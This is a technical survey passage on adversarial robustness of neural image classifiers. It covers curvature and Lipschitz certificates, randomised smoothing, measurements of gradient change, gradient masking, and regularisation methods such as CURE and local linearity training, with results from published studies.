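The bound βs²/2 assumes that the score curves downwards as fast as it can anywhere. But we can also compute the Hessian at x. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, use it together with a bound κ on how fast the Hessian changes. Let λ be the largest rate at which the score curves downwards at x, or zero if it doesn't curve downwards in any direction. Then the score stays positive at distance s if

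gs + λs²/2 + κs³/6 < m.

This bound is at least as tight as the curvature bound for distances up to 3(β − λ)/κ. If λ = 0.5 and κ = 2 in the example with m = 1, the new bound certifies a radius of 0.46 instead of 0.43. Entesari and Fazlyab extend the composition rule by one derivative to bound κ for a whole network.

They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor drone steered by a tanh network with six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons. They used branch and bound to compute where the drone could be after each of ten time steps, and compared the method with Sharifi and Fazlyab's local bounds. At a tolerance of 0.01, the new method needed about 120,000 pieces instead of 908,000, and 109 seconds instead of 320. At a tolerance of 0.001, it needed 435,000 pieces instead of 1.6 million, but the time only fell from 555 to 531 seconds because each piece took over three times as long.

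Bounds on higher derivatives also help with Lipschitz networks. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, bound the second and third derivatives of networks used to prove that a controlled machine remains stable. They train a function that should decrease as the machine moves, except close to its target, and then verify by branch and bound that it does.

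For a cart balancing a pole, with a four-layer network, their method verified one of the required properties in 0.5 seconds, compared with 7.7 seconds for α,β-CROWN, a successor of CROWN. But the time rose steeply with the number of inputs. With two-layer networks, the hardest property took 0.7 seconds for a pendulum with two inputs and about 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight.

### The best current certificates

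For Euclidean distance, the strongest certificates currently come from Lipschitz networks and randomised smoothing, according to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026). A 1-Lipschitz network is built so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs. Its vector of class scores has L = 1, so the certified radius is m/√2.

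Large 1-Lipschitz networks do considerably better on CIFAR-10 than the curvature methods in the table. *LipNeXt* (2026) lists an SLL network with 236 million weights that reaches 73.3% accuracy and certified accuracies of 64.8%, 55.7% and 47.1% at the same three radii. The best curvature results without 1-Lipschitz layers are 52.1%, 40.8% and 29.2%. Part of this gap may be due to size, since the SLL network has about 59 times as many weights. The paper's own design, also called LipNeXt, scales to billions of weights and improves on earlier networks by nearly every measure. One exception is certified accuracy at the largest of these radii on CIFAR-10, where an earlier network, AOL, reaches 49.0%.

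Randomised smoothing replaces a classifier with a smoothed version, which outputs the class that the original predicts most often when random noise is added to the input. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ, let p be the probability of that class. If p is greater than 1/2, the smoothed prediction can't change within a distance of

τ·Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. For τ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.58.

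Smoothing works for any classifier because averaging over noise limits how much the gradient can change. The probability p, as a function of the input, has a curvature constant of at most about 0.48/τ², even if the original classifier is a ReLU network or has jumps. But the certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. In practice, one also has to estimate p from many noisy copies of the input, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reduces this computation by nearly a factor of ten by approximating the effect of the noise analytically.

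Its published results use a different distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, so they can't be compared with the Euclidean figures above. They do show how much smoothing depends on training. On CIFAR-10, an earlier method with uniform noise certified 69.8% of images at a radius of 0.5 when the network was trained on noisy images, but only 10.2% when it wasn't, which is about as accurate as guessing.

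### Where curvature certificates fail

The bound on β grows quickly with depth unless the Lipschitz constants are small. Suppose every layer has L = 2 and β = 1. The composition rule gives a bound of 1 for one layer, 6 for two, 28 for three and 120 for four. If every layer has L = 1 instead, the bounds are 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Wei and colleagues find the same linear growth for tanh networks made of 1-Lipschitz layers, with β at most 0.77 times the number of hidden layers. But the most successful 1-Lipschitz designs often use layers that preserve the gradient's length as far as possible. If this brings g close to L, the Lipschitz certificate is nearly as large as m/g, so a bound on curvature adds little.

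The number of gradients needed grows with the number of classes, from nine for CIFAR-10 to 999 for the usual version of ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Branch and bound is infeasible for images because halving the range of every input just once produces 2³⁰⁷² pieces for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 64 for the quadrotor's six inputs.

If the attacker may change each of the d pixel values by up to ε, the curvature term also grows with d. The largest step then has Euclidean length ε√d, so the usual conversion gives a curvature term of βε²d/2. For ε = 1/255, this is about 0.02β for a CIFAR-10 image and 1.16β for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

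The curvature results above stop at CIFAR-10, but other certificates cover datasets with larger images. *LipNeXt* lists an earlier Lipschitz network, BRONet, that certifies 29.0% of images at radius 0.14 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Smoothing methods certify images from ImageNet.

The formulas don't work for ReLU networks because β is infinite. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, also makes β infinite. Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation makes a certificate possible, but only for the new network. Certifying the original ReLU network requires using its Lipschitz constant, the distances to the borders of its linear regions, or a method such as CROWN.

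## Measuring gradient change in a trained network

The proven bounds on gradient change are often too loose to be useful for a trained network of ordinary size, so researchers estimate the change by computing gradients at and around a sample of test inputs. Four common measurements are the cosine between two gradients, the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, the local linearity error, and the gap between one-step and multi-step attacks. In the formulas below, h is either the score f or the loss.

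### The cosine between two gradients

Compute the gradient at x, add random noise η of the chosen size, compute the gradient again, and take

cos = ∇h(x)·∇h(x + η) / (‖∇h(x)‖·‖∇h(x + η)‖).

A cosine of 1 means the gradient has kept its direction, and 0 means it has turned by a right angle. Computing the cosine takes two gradients per input. Andriushchenko and Flammarion introduced it in 2020 as part of a training penalty, GradAlign. *SORA* (2026) monitors training with a similar cosine that reuses gradients from adversarial training, so it adds almost no computation.

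The cosine does not measure changes in length, so a gradient that grows tenfold without turning still gives a cosine of 1. A random point is also a poor substitute for the worst point, because in high dimensions a random step barely moves along the direction in which the gradient changes most.

Another way to measure gradient change is to compare gradients at successive steps of an attack. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, did this for two small networks trained adversarially on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of pictures of clothing. Early in the attack, the mean cosine between successive gradients was 0.76 for the network trained with pixel changes of up to 0.1, and 0.20 for the network trained with changes of up to 0.2. Durgule's main analysis of the attack paths used size 0.1, where the network with the less stable gradient was slightly more robust, with a robust accuracy of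 75% compared with 73%. Under attacks of size 0.2, the difference was much larger, at 68% compared with 8%.

### The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian

The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian H, in absolute value, is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes at x. Power iteration finds it by starting with a random unit vector v and repeating

v ← Hv/‖Hv‖.

Each multiplication stretches v most along the eigenvector with the largest absolute eigenvalue, so v turns towards that eigenvector and vᵀHv approaches its eigenvalue. If h is the score, a negative value means the score curves downwards along v.

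The product Hv can be computed without storing H, which would have about 23 billion entries for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. Hv is the gradient of the number ∇h(x)·v, with v held fixed, and takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary gradients. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) uses 50 iterations for the parameter Hessian. The same procedure works for the input Hessian if one differentiates with respect to the input.

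The parameter Hessian can't replace the input Hessian here. *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) compared two networks of the same design, both with about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Under attack, one network's accuracy fell to 44.7% and the other's to 0%. Plots of the loss against the weights looked much the same for both, while plots against the input showed a wide, flat valley for the robust network and a narrow, steep one for the other.

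For a ReLU network, the Hessian of the score is zero at almost every input, so power iteration on the exact Hessian finds nothing. One can use a finite difference of gradients instead:

Hv ≈ [∇f(x + tv) − ∇f(x)]/t,

with t large enough for the step to cross many borders between linear regions. The result then depends on t. In the random ReLU network with 10,000 inputs, a step of 0.1 in a fixed direction gives a curvature estimate about three times as large as a step of 1. Estimates for ReLU networks are comparable only if they use the same t.

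With a smooth activation, the eigenvalue describes only x, not the rest of the ball.

### The local linearity error

The local linearity error is the largest gap between h and its tangent in the ball:

γ(r) = max |h(x + u) − h(x) − ∇h(x)·u|, over all u with ‖u‖ ≤ r.

Gradient ascent can estimate the largest gap in the ball. It starts from a small random u, repeatedly steps in the direction that widens the gap, and moves back into the ball after any step that leaves it. Up to sign, the gradient of the gap with respect to u is ∇h(x + u) − ∇h(x), so the search needs no second derivatives. Ten steps from each of five starting points take about 50 gradient evaluations.

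The straight-line inequality shows that γ(r) is at most r·ω(r), so an error of γ at radius r means the gradient changes by at least γ/r somewhere in the ball. A small error doesn't prove the gradient is stable, as the ripple 1 + 0.001·cos(1000x) showed. The measure also counts places where the score lies above its tangent, even though these are harmless.

### One-step and multi-step attacks

One test for gradient change is to run FGSM and PGD with the same perturbation size and subtract the accuracy under PGD from the accuracy under FGSM. FGSM depends more on the gradient at x than PGD does, so a large gap suggests that the gradient changes within the ball. FGSM needs one gradient per image, while a typical PGD test, with 20 steps from each of three random starting points, needs 60.

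In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) tested many networks on CIFAR-10 with pixel changes of up to 8/255. The table shows five of them. Gradient length is the average length of the loss gradient at the test images, and the cosine compares the FGSM and PGD perturbations. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks, one of which uses no gradients.

| Network | Gradient length | Cosine | Accuracy under FGSM | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
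|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 20 epochs | 0.254 | 0.29 | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 0.068 | 0.06 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| WideResNet-28, 100 epochs | 0.206 | 0.07 | 28% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD-trained | 0.020 | 0.72 | 35% | 29.5% | 27.5% |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.022 | 0.45 | 76% | 73.5% | 39% |

After 100 epochs (passes through the training data) of ordinary training, ResNet-18 looks fairly robust under FGSM but has zero accuracy under PGD. After 20 epochs, the two accuracies differ by only 3 points, but the low cosine shows that the gradient is already unstable. The difference is small because the network is so fragile that FGSM succeeds even with a poor direction.

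A small gap can also mean that both attacks fail. Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence, has a gap of 2.5 points, but AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to 39%. Gomes's percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests samples of about 200 images, so small differences in the table mean little.

### Why a search gives only a lower bound

A search visits only finitely many points in the ball, so it can underestimate the largest gradient change but never overestimate it. It can therefore prove that a gradient is unstable, but not that it is stable. Power iteration can likewise underestimate the largest absolute eigenvalue at x but never overestimate it, because vᵀHv never exceeds that value.

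*Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the output of softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, changes by at most half as much as its input. The paper also perturbs the inputs of softmax inside three vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The largest ratios of output change to input change are all below 1/2. Without the proof, these samples could not have ruled out a larger ratio at an untested input.

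### An example in two dimensions

Let

f(x₁, x₂) = 1 − 0.5x₁ − (10x₂)⁴,

with x at the origin and a ball of radius 0.12. The gradient is (−0.5, −40·(10x₂)³), which at the origin is (−0.5, 0). Judging by this gradient, the sign flips only at a distance of 2. The input Hessian at the origin is zero, so it gives no warning either. FGSM moves to (0.12, 0), where the score is still 0.94, and PGD started exactly at the origin never leaves the x₁ axis.

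The gap between f and its tangent is (10u₂)⁴. From any starting point off the x₁ axis, the gap grows fastest along x₂, so fixed-length steps soon reach the edge of the ball at (0, 0.12) or (0, −0.12). The gap there is 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, and the score is −1.07. The score changes sign at a distance of about 0.1, a twentieth of the distance the tangent predicts.

Dividing the error by the radius proves that the gradient changes by at least 17 in the ball. The true change is 69, while the gradient at the origin has length 0.5.

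In two dimensions, the cosine between the gradients at the input and at a random nearby point would usually reveal the problem too. At (0.08, 0.08), it is 0.02. But if the input has another 3,070 coordinates that don't affect f, a random step of length 0.12 typically changes x₂ by only 0.002, and the cosine differs from 1 by less than a millionth. The search for the local linearity error still works, because the gap has no slope along the extra coordinates.

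*A Geometric Probe of the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off* (2026) describes a similar effect in trained networks when coordinates with constant values are added to the images. These values never vary during training, so training doesn't limit how the loss depends on them. The loss can be flat at a training image and still rise sharply along the added coordinates.

### Gradient masking

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) defines a network as masking its gradients if the gradient's direction at an input is of little use for finding the nearest adversarial examples. Masking makes attacks that follow the gradient fail without moving the adversarial examples any farther from the input.

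A small gradient at a data point is no evidence of robustness, because the largest gradient length anywhere in the ball limits how fast the function can change there. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) call this maximum the local Lipschitz constant in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* Training can also flatten the loss around the data without moving the decision boundary further away. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) does this on purpose with label smoothing, which sets the target probability of the correct class slightly below 1. This smooths the loss and shrinks the gradients near the training images, so the network appears more robust than it is.

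In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that many recent defences owed their apparent robustness to masking. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) summarises the three causes they identified:

- Some defences include an operation without a useful derivative, or cause numerical errors, so the gradient is missing or wrong.
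- Others make random choices at test time, so the gradient differs from one run to the next.
- In others, the gradient is too small or too large for an attack to use.

Athalye and his co-authors replaced the broken operations with differentiable approximations and averaged gradients over the random choices. This gave them usable gradients again, and their attacks defeated most of these defences.

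They also advised evaluators to suspect masking if one-step attacks beat multi-step attacks, if attacks without gradients beat attacks with them, or if accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit. Adversarial Interpolation still had 4% accuracy under unlimited PGD in Gomes's tests, even though such an attacker could turn every image the same grey.

Evaluations now usually start with AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020 and needs no tuning for each network. For a new kind of defence, the evaluator should also design an adaptive attack, which targets the way that defence works. The 2024 evaluation of "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" found severe gradient masking that two existing tests would have revealed. One of these tests plots the loss over a plane through the input, with one axis pointing towards a known adversarial example. For this defence,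 the plotted surface was full of spikes and local minima.

A smooth loss plot along random directions is weak evidence against gradient masking, because random directions usually miss the few in which the loss rises steeply. *DRIFT* (2025) checks its own defence with two random directions and finds a smooth, almost flat surface. Its plot also covers a very small area if both directions have length 1, as the paper's term "orthonormal" implies. The plot then extends only 0.012 from the input along each axis, while changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 3/255 moves the image by 0.65.

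### Saturated softmax outputs

The loss gradient may also be small only because the network's scores are large. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that softmax assigns to the correct class. When the correct class's score is far above the others, this probability is almost 1 and the loss is nearly flat.

With two classes, cross-entropy is the logistic loss. If the margin is 2 and its gradient has length 1, the loss gradient has length 0.12. Multiplying the last layer's weights and biases by ten raises the margin to 20 and shrinks the length of the loss gradient to about 0.00000002, without changing any decision. The curvature and local linearity error of the loss shrink almost as much.

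FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so small values alone don't stop it. But once the margin exceeds about 100, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the loss gradient to zero, and the attack has no signs to use.

Measuring the margin instead of the loss avoids saturation. Yu and colleagues plot the margin because their plots of the cross-entropy loss had large blank areas where the network was confident. The margin plots showed the margin's slope in those areas and also the decision boundary, where the margin is zero. AutoAttack includes a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.

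### Gradient size and vulnerability

The average size of the loss gradient can predict adversarial vulnerability well if the perturbations are small and the gradients aren't masked. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with several kinds of gradient penalty and adversarial training, each at many strengths. They measured how often a PGD attack changed the predicted class. When they plotted this rate against the average gradient size, the networks lay almost on a single curve, regardless of the training method.

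The attack in this experiment changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the 8/255 that Gomes used. The gradient can change little over such a short distance. At 8/255, the relation fails for Gomes's ordinary networks. ResNet-18's average gradient was just over a quarter as long after 100 epochs as after 20, but PGD reduced accuracy to zero in both cases.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also studied how vulnerability depends on the number of input values, d. In a random linear function with weights of size about 1/√d, changing every input value by ε can shift the score by about ε√d. They prove that, at the start of training, vulnerability also grows as √d in a broad class of ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, almost regardless of how the layers are connected.

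To test whether the growth survives training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a separate network for each size. The average sum of the absolute gradient entries still grew in proportion to √d, and the networks became more vulnerable but no less accurate. The larger images contain no new information, and a network that first averaged the copies would be no more vulnerable than one trained on the originals, so the extra vulnerability comes from the networks rather than the data. Strong adversarial training weakened the growth and eventually removed it.

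During training, the average gradient size fell on the training images but rose on the test images. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues conclude that gradient properties generalise poorly, and suggest that networks may return to the gradients they had at the start of training when evaluated away from the training images.

Saturation may explain part of this difference. As training increases the scores, the loss gradient shrinks at correctly classified images, which eventually include almost all training images. The gradient grows at misclassified test images because the loss isn't flat there. But the networks' decisions also became easier to change as training continued, and larger scores alone would not cause that. Measuring a network's gradients on its training images can therefore make it look safer than it is.

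### ResNets and vision transformers

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, measured how far the gradient's direction can turn in two widely used architectures, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They trained both from scratch on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and searched for the nearby input x′ that maximises

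R = ‖g(x)/‖g(x)‖ − g(x′)/‖g(x′)‖‖,

where g is the gradient of the predicted class's log-probability. (The search also includes a very small penalty for changing the class probabilities.) If the gradient turns by an angle α, then R = 2·sin(α/2), so R lies between 0 and 2.

Without regularisation, R averaged 0.61 for ResNet-50 and 0.11 for ViT-B/16, which correspond to angles of about 36° and 6°. The spread was large, at ±0.5 for ResNet-50 and ±0.1 for ViT-B/16. The search radius was 1, about 0.25% of the length of a typical input after rescaling. So an unregularised ResNet's gradient can change direction considerably over a very short distance.

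These figures don't show that transformers in general have more stable gradients. The transformer was less accurate (67% compared with 77%), was trained with a lower learning rate and used ReLU instead of its usual GELU activation. The search took only ten steps of size 0.01. If that is the Euclidean length of each step, the search covered at most a tenth of the radius, and the true maxima could be much higher. The gradient of the log-probability combines the gradients of all class scores in proportions that depend on the input, so it can change direction even within one linear region of a ReLU network. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave pretrained transformers and the full ImageNet collection to future work.

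The type of attention also affects the size of the gradient. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) studies differential attention, which computes two attention maps and subtracts λ times one from the other to suppress irrelevant context. If the gradients of the two maps point in opposite directions, the subtraction produces a longer gradient. With λ = 0.8 and gradients of equal length, the result is 1.8 times as long as either one, compared with 0.2 times if they point the same way. In vision transformers, differential attention gave larger estimates of the local Lipschitz constant than standard attention, and attacks on it generally succeeded at least as often. These experiments measure the size of the gradient, but not how much it changes within the ball.

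## Training for small and stable gradients

Adversarial training makes the input gradient smaller and more stable, although its objective has no term for either property. It is slow because every training step includes a multi-step attack. Several faster methods instead train on the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the gradient's size or on how much the gradient changes.

### What each penalty controls

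The penalties usually act on the loss ℓ, not on the score f. For a small perturbation u,

ℓ(x + u) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ(x)·u + ½uᵀHu,

where H is the input Hessian of the loss. Ordinary training lowers only ℓ(x). Adversarial training lowers the left-hand side at the worst u that an attack can find. The other methods target particular terms:

- A gradient-norm penalty shrinks ∇ℓ(x)·u.
- Curvature regularisation (CURE) shrinks ½uᵀHu.
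- Local linearity regularisation shrinks the gap between ℓ(x + u) and its tangent, which includes all terms from the second order upwards. It usually shrinks ∇ℓ(x)·u as well.
- Low-curvature networks limit H relative to the length of the gradient, by restricting the layers themselves.

Write g for the length of ∇ℓ(x) and ν for the largest eigenvalue of H, and suppose the network makes an error once the loss has risen by c. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, show that if the quadratic approximation holds, the nearest adversarial example is at least

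(−g + √(g² + 2νc))/ν

away. This is the formula of the curvature certificate with the loss in place of the margin. It is only an estimate here, because ν describes the curvature at x and not in the rest of the ball.

With c = 1, g = 1 and ν = 4, the distance is 0.5. Removing the gradient increases it only to 0.71, because the curvature soon makes the loss steep again. Removing the curvature instead increases it only to 1, because the gradient is as long as before. Halving both increases the distance to 0.78, which is more than removing the gradient alone achieves.

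A penalty on gradient change alone would have no effect on a linear score such as 1 − 10x, which flips at a distance of 0.1. But the loss of a linear score is not linear. With two classes and the logistic loss, let p be the probability of the correct class. Then

H = p(1 − p)∇f∇fᵀ − (1 − p)∇²f.

The first part grows with the square of the score's gradient, even if the score has no curvature. A penalty on the curvature of the loss therefore also discourages steep scores. For example, suppose the margin is 2 and a linear score can fall by 4 within the ball. The loss then rises by 2.00, while its linear approximation rises by 0.48. The local linearity error of the loss is therefore 1.52, even though the score's gradient is constant.

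Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, prove a general version of this for cross-entropy. If γ is the local linearity error of the loss, then for every u in the ball

|∇ℓ(x)·u| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p),

where e is the error of a quadratic approximation that treats the class scores as linear. A small γ thus forces the linear term to be small too, provided that e is small and the network gives the correct class a reasonable probability.

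### Penalising the length of the gradient

Drucker and LeCun introduced gradient penalties in 1992 to improve accuracy on new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez used them against adversarial examples in 2017, but for years such penalties did poorly on ImageNet.

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, obtained much better results with the objective

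0.8·ℓ(x) + 1.2·(ε/s)·‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁.

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, ε is the largest permitted change per pixel, and dividing by s = 0.225 converts ε to the scale of the network's rescaled inputs. To first order, (ε/s)·‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ is the most an attacker can raise the loss. The objective is therefore a weighted version of the adversarial loss that uses a linear approximation of the loss at x instead of running an attack.

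Minimising a loss term that depends on the input gradient requires differentiating that gradient with respect to the weights. Each training step takes the equivalent of five passes through the network, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with a three-step attack. On eight V100 processors, each batch took 1.85 seconds with this method, 0.75 with ordinary training and 2.94 with adversarial training.

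The main experiment trained Swin-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet with ε = 4/255, starting from a network already trained on the task. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack at three perturbation sizes.

| Training | Accuracy | At 1/255 | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

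The penalty falls short of adversarial training by 0.4, 1.2 and 4.5 percentage points. The gap grows faster than the perturbation, as one would expect if the penalty controls the first-order term and the remaining loss comes from curvature. The comparison is imperfect because the adversarially trained network was trained only for 4/255 and might have done better at the smaller sizes if trained on them. Under 100-step PGD, the gap kept growing with the perturbation but stayed below 10 points up to 32/255.

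The penalty worked only with a smooth activation. A ResNet-50 with GELU reached a robust accuracy of 30.0%, close to the 32.6% from adversarial training. With ReLU, robust accuracy was only 6.8%, and ordinary accuracy fell to 17%. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute this to jumps in the ReLU network's gradient, because of which following the penalty's derivative may not reduce the penalty. They also needed an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate, and suggest that earlier attempts may have failed partly because they lacked these.

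### Curvature regularisation

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues arrived at their penalty by studying how adversarial training changes the loss. They started with ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos, and trained them further on adversarial examples. They estimated the eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 test images from differences between gradients, and found that the large eigenvalues were much smaller after the adversarial training.

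The extra training also changed how well attacks with ε = 4/255 worked on the CIFAR-10 network. Before it, accuracy was 38.0% under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. Afterwards, accuracy was 61.0% and 56.9%, so a single gradient step had become almost as effective as twenty.

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022) measured the same effect in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*. For ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, the average spectral norm of the input Hessian was about 6,060 after ordinary training and 501 after adversarial training.

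CURE aims to produce this low curvature directly. One could penalise the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which equals the average of ‖Hz‖² over random normal vectors z. Estimating that average well takes many directions, so CURE uses only one, in which the curvature tends to be high:

ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖², with z = sign(∇ℓ(x))/‖sign(∇ℓ(x))‖.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues penalize the squared change in the loss gradient after a step of length h in the FGSM direction. They justify this direction by comparing the gradient with the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian. The absolute cosine between them averaged 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after it, whereas two random directions would give about 0.02.

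"Robustness via Curvature Regularization, and Vice Versa" applied CURE for 20 epochs to networks that had already been trained normally. On CIFAR-10, under a 20-step PGD attack at ε = 8/255, robust accuracy rose from 0% to 36.3% for ResNet-18 and 41.4% for WideResNet. Adversarial training reached 43.7% and 45.8% on the same two architectures. On SVHN, under a ten-step PGD attack at ε = 12/255, CURE reached 28.4%, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. There was little sign of gradient masking, since increasing the number of PGD steps to 100 lowered the WideResNet's result only to 41.1%, and an attack without gradients was weaker than PGD.

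The penalty takes two backward passes to compute, while a strong attack takes about ten. The saving depends on the number of attack steps. When Srinivas and colleagues compared CURE with adversarial training that used three PGD steps, both took about 500 seconds per epoch.

### Local linearity regularisation

CURE checks the gradient at one other point, chosen by a formula. Qin and colleagues instead search the ball for the point u* where the tangent's prediction of the loss is worst, and minimise

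ℓ(x) + λ·γ(ε) + μ·|∇ℓ(x)·u*|.

Here γ(ε), the local linearity error, is the size of the gap at u*. The last term is needed because the loss at any point of the ball can differ from ℓ(x) by the tangent's predicted change plus γ(ε). The objective bounds this predicted change only in the direction u*, which needn't be the steepest direction.

The method still requires a search at each training step, but a short one is often enough. On CIFAR-10, a WideResNet trained with two search steps and μ = 0 kept 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, while the same network trained on two-step adversarial examples kept 0%.

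Qin and colleagues also retrained the rival methods with the same architecture and a softplus activation. The table shows their results for WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The stronger attack targets each wrong class separately, with 200 steps from each of 20 starting points. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against the stability of predictions.

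| Training | Accuracy | Under 20 sign-gradient steps | Under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.3% | 57.9% | 49.8% |
| CURE | 84.5% | 49.4% | 45.5% |
| TRADES | 88.1% | 53.0% | 50.5% |
| Local linearity | 86.3% | 56.4% | 52.8% |

Adversarial training had the highest accuracy under the weaker attack, but its accuracy was 8 points lower under the stronger one. For local linearity regularisation the drop was less than 4 points, as expected if its loss is easier for an attack to search. A published CURE network had a robust accuracy of 37.6%, lower than that of the retrained one.

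On ImageNet, with ResNet-152 and ε = 4/255, local linearity regularisation with two search steps reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training with 30 steps. The tests covered only 1,000 images, but a 7-point gap is too large to be mostly chance. Local linearity regularisation also took 7 hours to train instead of 36, on 128 of Google's TPU processors. At ε = 16/255, both methods had only about 6% accuracy under attack, and local linearity regularisation had much lower ordinary accuracy, 51.2% compared with 64.1%. Qin and colleagues doubt that 16/255 is a sensible target, because attacks of that size could erase parts of an image and add faint new objects.

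They also tested whether penalising the linearity error alone is enough. Without the gradient term, robust accuracy fell from 51.1% to 49.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.0% to 41.3% on ImageNet. So most of the benefit remained, which is consistent with their inequality, but the gradient term clearly helped on ImageNet.

### Low-curvature networks

Srinivas and colleagues build low curvature into the network, so that training needs neither second derivatives nor a search. They also divide the Hessian's norm by the gradient's length, so that their measure of curvature does not depend on the scale of the function:

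C(x) = ‖H‖/‖∇ℓ(x)‖.

(A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If this normalised curvature is at most C throughout a ball, the gradient's length grows by a factor of at most e^(Cs) over a distance s. Adding up the changes along a straight path of length r shows that the gradient changes by at most g(e^(Cr) − 1) and the loss by at most

g(e^(Cr) − 1)/C.

The paper states slightly looser versions of both bounds. When Cr is small, the bound on the loss is close to gr, the value given by the tangent. Reducing C can't bring the bound below gr, and reducing g doesn't change the exponential factor.

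To limit C, the method changes three parts of the network:

- The activation is softplus, shifted down so that it passes through zero. Its normalised curvature is at most its sharpness α. As α falls to zero, it approaches the straight line z/2.
- Every convolutional and fully connected layer is divided by its spectral norm, which makes that norm exactly 1.
- Each batch normalisation layer, which rescales its inputs using averages from training, has a learned limit K on its Lipschitz constant.

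Training then adds the penalty

λ₁·Σα + λ₂·Σlog K

to the loss, with one α for each activation layer and one K for each batch normalisation layer. The theoretical bound on C multiplies the values of K together, which would make the penalty grow exponentially with depth. Srinivas and colleagues therefore add their logarithms instead. The penalty depends only on these learned numbers, so it costs almost nothing to compute. An epoch took about 160 seconds, compared with 100 for ordinary training, mainly because of the division by spectral norms.

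The table compares seven ways of training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. The gradient lengths and curvatures are averages over test images. The attack is PGD with perturbations limited to a Euclidean norm of 0.1 or 0.2, and adversarial training used perturbations of size 0.1.

| Training | Gradient length | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Under attack, 0.1 | Under attack, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
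| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 37.6% | 16.1% |
| Low-curvature | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.2% | 39.7% | 17.7% |
| Softplus, weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4% | 38.0% | 16.2% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2% | 61.1% | 38.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5% | 61.3% | 39.0% |
| Low-curvature, gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% | 63.4% | 42.7% |
| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% | 64.7% | 45.0% |

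Training the low-curvature design with a gradient penalty took about 350 seconds per epoch. The combination reduced normalised curvature more than tenfold and came within about 2 points of adversarial training. It also made the gradient about ten times as stable under small random noise, although random noise is a much milder test than searching for the worst point in the ball.

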